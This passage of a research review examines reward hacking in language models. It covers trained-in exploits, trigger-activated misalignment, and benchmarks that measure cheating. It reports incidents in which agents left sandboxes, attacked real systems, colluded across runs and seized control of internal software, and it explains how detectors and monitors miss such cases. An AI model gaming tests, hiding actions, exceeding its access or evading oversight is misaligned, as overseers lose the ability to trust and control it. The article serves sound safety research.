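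The researchers' starting model never made an unauthorised attack in these simulations, but that comparison alone can't separate the effect of the exploits from that of the extensive additional reinforcement learning. The researchers tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training may have contributed to recent real incidents. They also warn that ordinary alignment tests barely reveal the problem, because most have no grader to satisfy.

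The July and August results conflict less than they seem to. In both, reward hacking spread to new tasks that offered a reward but not to situations without one. Hacker-Opus did far more damage in pursuit of reward, perhaps because it was more capable or was trained in more realistic environments. MacDiarmid's model is the exception, since it discussed harmful goals in conversations that offered no reward.

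Training a model on exploits that cause minor harm can make it more likely to carry out seriously harmful ones. In a study that used 8,993 scenarios, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on exploits that caused only minor harm, and its rate of successful reward hacking on scenarios that required serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. When they fine-tuned it only on scenarios without oversight, its success at exploits that required evading oversight rose from 23 to 50 percent. All the scenarios were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made this transfer easier than it would be between real tasks.

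### Misbehaviour behind a trigger

A model can pass every ordinary test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They tested several interventions that seemed to work by asking the treated models the same eight open questions, such as what they would wish for, with and without cues from the training data.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | With a cue from training |
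|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cue for the first two rows was an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, and for the third it was a note that the user was preparing materials for a class. Harmless training after the insecure code left very little misalignment, while mixing the two kinds of data left a lot. The third row also weakens the earlier evidence from the teaching requests, because it shows that the explanation in the prompt had prevented misalignment under ordinary prompts but had not removed it altogether. But GPT-4o, trained on the same teaching data, showed almost none even with the cue.

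Inoculation prompting can leave a model with triggers that bring the suppressed behaviour back. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with harmless data. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of its answers to questions in the training format. The researchers then trained it with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the behaviour as long as the prompt was absent. When they restored the prompt, the models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. With another inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the behaviour back.

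Most of these experiments trained models on fixed answers that other models had written. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, often with written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested each of these differences separately, using models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions:

- GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time under the restored prompt when it had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6 percent when it had trained on its own. Similar and opposite prompts no longer triggered any.
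- DeepSeek-V3.1 had a rate of 18.4 percent after training on answers written without reasoning. This fell to 3.1 percent when the answers included reasoning, and to 6.3 percent when the researchers generated answers with reasoning and then removed it.

Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. These differences may partly explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues got better results. They also measured misalignment without restoring the training prompt, so their 75 to 90 percent reduction does not show whether that prompt can act as a trigger. When they tried inoculation on rewritten, prerecorded rollouts instead of during reinforcement learning, it didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, which they leave to future work.

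*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studies a possible fix, which is to record an inoculated model's answers without the permission and then train the model to give the same answers with it. Developers can train against their own inoculation prompt because they know what it is, but they are less likely to guess that an opposite or innocent-looking prompt will have the same effect.

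### Does permission teach the exploit?

An obvious objection to inoculation prompting is that it encourages the policy to do what the designers don't want, and the evidence partly supports this. In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, models learned to reward hack fastest when the prompt asked them to. In Countdown-Code, the model trained with permission to cheat also lost some of its ability to solve the puzzles; a policy that passes by cheating gets little practice at solving them.

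Defenders of permitting an exploit reply that training will teach it anyway if the policy finds it and the grader rewards it. Permission then affects what else the policy learns. Whether permission is worthwhile depends on how likely the policy is to find the exploit unaided. Suppose the policy would try an exploit once in 100,000 rollouts without permission and in half of them with it. In a run of 10,000 rollouts, it would probably never find the exploit without permission, so permission would create the problem it was meant to contain. If the policy would find the exploit unaided within the first few hundred rollouts, permission does much less harm.

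The strength of the wording involves a similar trade-off. The prompts that protect best also bring out the exploit most strongly, so they most reduce the model's practice at solving tasks honestly. They may also leave stronger triggers for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by Bejjani, who fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. The prompts that best prevented misalignment in ordinary use also caused the most misalignment when Bejjani restored them, and the two effects were almost perfectly correlated.

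Real users could accidentally supply such a trigger by telling a coding agent that only the test results matter, which may nearly match the wording of an inoculation prompt. The importance of this varies by model. The Qwen models that EleutherAI fine-tuned on exploits mostly needed such a request, while its GPT-OSS models did not.

A related method, recontextualisation, avoids encouraging the exploit. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, Azarbal and colleagues (2026) generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train the model on those answers paired with a prompt that permits misbehaviour. In the booking task, the model would write its function after being told to leave the tests alone, then be trained on that function with an instruction that allows editing the tests. The model thus practises working honestly even when its instructions would let it cheat.

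## Measuring gaming in finished models

After repairing graders, monitoring training and rewording instructions, a developer needs to know whether the finished model games its tasks less often. Training scores can't show this because the model was trained to raise them. The developer has to test the model on new tasks, with a rule for what counts as cheating and a way to detect it.

### Deciding how a cheat counts

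Evaluators should score correctness and integrity separately, as Thaman did in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, because a single pass rate mixes the two. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 60 honestly, passes 20 by cheating, and fails 20, including 5 where it tried to cheat. Its pass rate is 80%, but it solved only 60% of the tasks honestly and tried to cheat on 25%.

| Treatment of passes obtained by cheating | Success rate |
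|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 80% |
| Leave them out | 75% (60 of 80) |
| Count them as failures | 60% |

The exploit rate is 20 percent if only successful cheats count and 25 percent if failed attempts count too. Before they see any results, evaluators should decide whether to count failed attempts and whether to leave tasks where the model cheated out of its score. Otherwise, they can pick whichever rules suit their conclusion. Leaving those tasks out inflates the score of a model that cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, because many of the tasks it would have failed are not counted.

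In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Rogero, Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same software, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what Sol could do.

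A moderate number of cheats can have this effect because the time horizon comes from a curve fitted to success rates on tasks of different lengths. Suppose a model honestly solves 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 40 percent of 16-hour tasks, passes another 20 percent of the 16-hour tasks by cheating, and has log-odds of success that fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. If cheats count as failures, the curve crosses 50 percent at about 8.5 hours. If evaluators exclude the cheating attempts, the crossing moves to 16 hours, and if cheats count as successes, it moves to about 50 hours, well beyond the longest task in the test.

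Evaluators also have to read the logs, because a model may have cheated to get a correct answer. The logs should include the model's actions as well as its written reasoning. Rogero cites Thaman's finding that 72 percent of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, so a monitor that looked only for such reasoning would miss the rest. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI asks that reports describe how the evaluators checked for reward hacking, and for refusals that might obscure the behaviour they meant to test.

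The test environments should not be used in training, because a model trained on one may have learned to avoid the one exploit it contains but still use others.

### Eight environments and the effect of reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings, most of which don't involve programming.

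| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a feedback link from hostile customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer when the task description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email about replacing the assistant more often than one about replacing another product |
| Sales | Logging invalid sales to reach a quota |
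| Programming, easy and hard (two settings) | Passing a set of tests that includes an incorrect one |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highly |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action linked to high reward |

In the customer service and email settings, a single action proves nothing, because a model might forget a link for innocent reasons. The researchers therefore compared two conditions:

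gaming rate = max(0, rate in the tempting condition − rate in the ordinary condition).

If a model withholds the link from 30 percent of hostile customers and 10 percent of friendly ones, its gaming rate is 20 percent. The zero floor slightly overstates low rates. With 100 conversations of each kind, a model that omits the link 20 percent of the time with both hostile and friendly customers would average a gaming rate of about 2 percent, because negative chance differences are raised to zero and can't cancel the positive ones.

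Every frontier model in the study gamed its task at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Average gaming rates were highest in the programming setting with easy problems, the multiple-choice setting with revealed scores, and the sales setting.

The researchers then looked for causes by comparing four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. A rate of 10 percent, for example, would rise to between 13 and 27 percent. The increase was smallest in a pair of OLMo models, the first of which had already learned from the written reasoning of other models trained this way.

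The relative increase averaged 301 percent across models in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others. Since these models' reinforcement learning included mathematics and programming, they may have learned exploits there and reused them. The researchers can't distinguish this explanation from a general change in how the models reason. Part of the increase also reflects ability, because the earlier models sometimes didn't get far enough in complicated tasks, such as data entry, to be able to cheat.

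More reasoning at test time had a smaller effect. All the models with adjustable reasoning gamed more at the high setting than at the low one, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases. Every model also gamed less with more reasoning in at least one environment. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of it.

Two changes to the prompt reduced gaming without ending it. Telling models they could skip an impossible data-entry task cut the gaming rate on that task to below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7 percent. Across the three impossible settings, the same kind of permission greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but the other models gamed as often as before or slightly more. An instruction that named and forbade the exploit almost eliminated gaming in the sales setting but had much less effect in programming.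 The researchers point out that developers can't write such an exact prohibition for exploits they haven't thought of.

### Gray Swan's tracker

These models are now old. The largest public comparison of recent models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models, and the published figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

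Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

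| Model | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but the order at the top is uncertain. With five runs per scenario, 0.8 percent would mean one cheat in 125 runs. A model that cheats 2 percent of the time would show one cheat or none in more than a quarter of such tests. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Rates such as 4.1 and 62.8 percent aren't multiples of 0.8, so the number of runs per scenario must have varied.

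Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories, so its independence depends partly on that policy.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes another benchmark, CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11 percent of the time on CheatBench, Gemini 75 percent and Grok 78 percent. On both benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Grok. But the second-lowest rate on CheatBench was 39 percent, for Muse Spark 1.3, so any OpenAI model in that comparison must have cheated at least 39 percent of the time, while OpenAI's models take the first four places on Gray Swan's list. The benchmarks may cover different model versions, and they don't count the same behaviour. A model's exploit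 rate on one set of tasks therefore doesn't carry over to others.

### Gaming outside benchmarks

Studying real use avoids the problem of artificial scenarios. In August 2026, the research group Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions for cases where the model lied about whether a task had succeeded, or weakened monitoring or review. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both behaviours, and that nearly 2 percent of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. Real sessions have no planted exploit or known answer to check against, so nobody can say how many cases Transluce missed.

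The most serious known case happened during an evaluation in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents were working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. They left their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. Their objective was a high score, and METR's investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked and were less focused on stealing answer keys.

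The environment's limits also failed to keep the agents off the internet, which they had no permission to reach, or to keep them working in isolation. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. An exploit rate counts each run separately, so it would not have shown that agents were cooperating across runs.

OpenAI had already had a warning. According to Rogero, its models had spent over two months exploiting an internal software management system, first to pass messages and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days they had found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero argues that training during this period reinforced cooperative searches for exploits.

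Anthropic has disclosed four incidents of its own, all in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope. Claude models attacked real systems in seven runs. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also faulted the models for dismissing evidence that the systems were real and pursuing the task recklessly.

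To test what drove the models, Anthropic changed the evidence they saw and restarted them from points in the recorded runs. When it added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued even when the evidence that the system was real was clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. In the original incidents, an internal research model had stopped by itself after realising that its target was real. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so a single log would have made it look safer than it was.

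### What the companies changed

In early July, OpenAI closed the routes it had found, but its agents found another. Anthropic made broader changes. It says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, and has expanded its alignment training. It has also hardened its training and evaluation environments, added monitoring, and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards.

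Anthropic's pre-release tests now include, for the first time, exercises that have no permitted solution and give mixed signs of whether they are real or simulated. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The fall from 80 to 30 percent doesn't show that repairing environments worked. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The behaviour didn't become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment training environments did reduce it on a separate test, which is evidence for alignment training but only indirect evidence for better graders or tighter limits.

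### Does a low exploit rate mean a better specification?

The same difficulty applies to every comparison between successive models. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Gemini 4 Neon cheats about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Either company may have repaired its environments, penalised exploits, changed its prompts or trained on more examples of honest work. The models may also differ in size and ability. Greater ability could raise or lower the rate of cheating, since the studies Rogero reviews disagree on whether more capable models cheat more.

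A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in an evaluation. But a model can notice without writing it down, and the researchers could see only part of most models' reasoning. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave. Rogero reports that in March 2026 Anthropic found runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which benchmark it was taking and tried to recover the answers. Two of the eighteen attempts succeeded.

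A measured rate can also be too high because the model recognizes that it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulated incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30 percent figure implies for real systems.

Detectors miss cases too. If a detector catches a share s of cheating runs and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones, a model with a true exploit rate p will have an observed rate of

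sp + f(1 − p).

Suppose one model cheats in 10 percent of runs and hides it well, so the detector catches 40 percent of the cases. Another cheats openly in 6 percent of runs, and the detector catches 90 percent. Without false alarms, the observed rates are 4.0 and 5.4 percent, so the model that cheats more gets the lower rate. False alarms matter just as much for rates as low as 0.8 percent, because a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest runs would give a higher rate than that to a model that never cheats.

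Anthropic's own searches show how easily a detector can miss an incident. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. In a test, a new monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

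Easy scenarios can make a model look more honest than it would be on hard ones. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a benchmark in which agents choose between a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful one that works. OpenAI's o3 chose the harmful method 2.2 percent of the time without pressure and 10.5 percent under the greatest pressure. When the harmful tool also had an innocent-sounding name, the rate reached 40.3 percent, even though the model knew the consequences. The benchmark measures harmful choices rather than reward hacking, but the same pattern appears in METR's work. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks, although Claude models have had some of the lowest rates on other tests.

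Whether a grader is visible can also affect a model's behavior. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* explains that Hacker-Opus, the model Anthropic trained on exploitable environments, refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to help by saying the work would be graded and making a grader visible.

### What a developer would have to publish

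To attribute a lower exploit rate to better specification, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the repairs. If it also added alignment training, it would need all four combinations of with and without each change. The rates in this table are invented.

| | Old environments | Repaired environments |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra alignment training | 20% | 12% |
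| With extra alignment training | 8% | 4% |

A developer that published results for only the first and last models would report a fall from 20 to 4 percent. In the table, the repairs lower the rate by 8 percentage points without the alignment training and by 4 with it, so even the complete results give no single figure for the repairs' effect. All four models should start from the same checkpoint and receive the same amount of reinforcement learning.

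The developer would also have to publish enough to let others check the rates:

- the rule for counting cheats, fixed in advance, with correctness scores and the number of runs for each task
- results on private environments that none of the models trained on, including hard and impossible tasks, with and without a visible grader
- the detector's rates of missed cheats and false alarms, measured separately for each model on cases with known answers
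- the results of several training runs for each combination, since chance can decide whether a model discovers an exploit

Reliably telling a rate of 8 percent from one of 4 percent takes about 550 independent runs per model, several times what Gray Swan appears to have used. Published results fall well short of this. Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, give exploit rates for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models in realistic coding environments. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the details are limited and that Anthropic hasn't released the tests, so nobody outside the company can repeat them on other models. Anthropic did attribute Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code for particular test cases partly to training that had rewarded it.

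Training a frontier model four times would be extremely expensive. Developers could instead run the comparison on smaller models or on a short final stage of training. However, small models barely learned to use exploits in the EleutherAI experiments, which suggests that the results might not hold at full scale.
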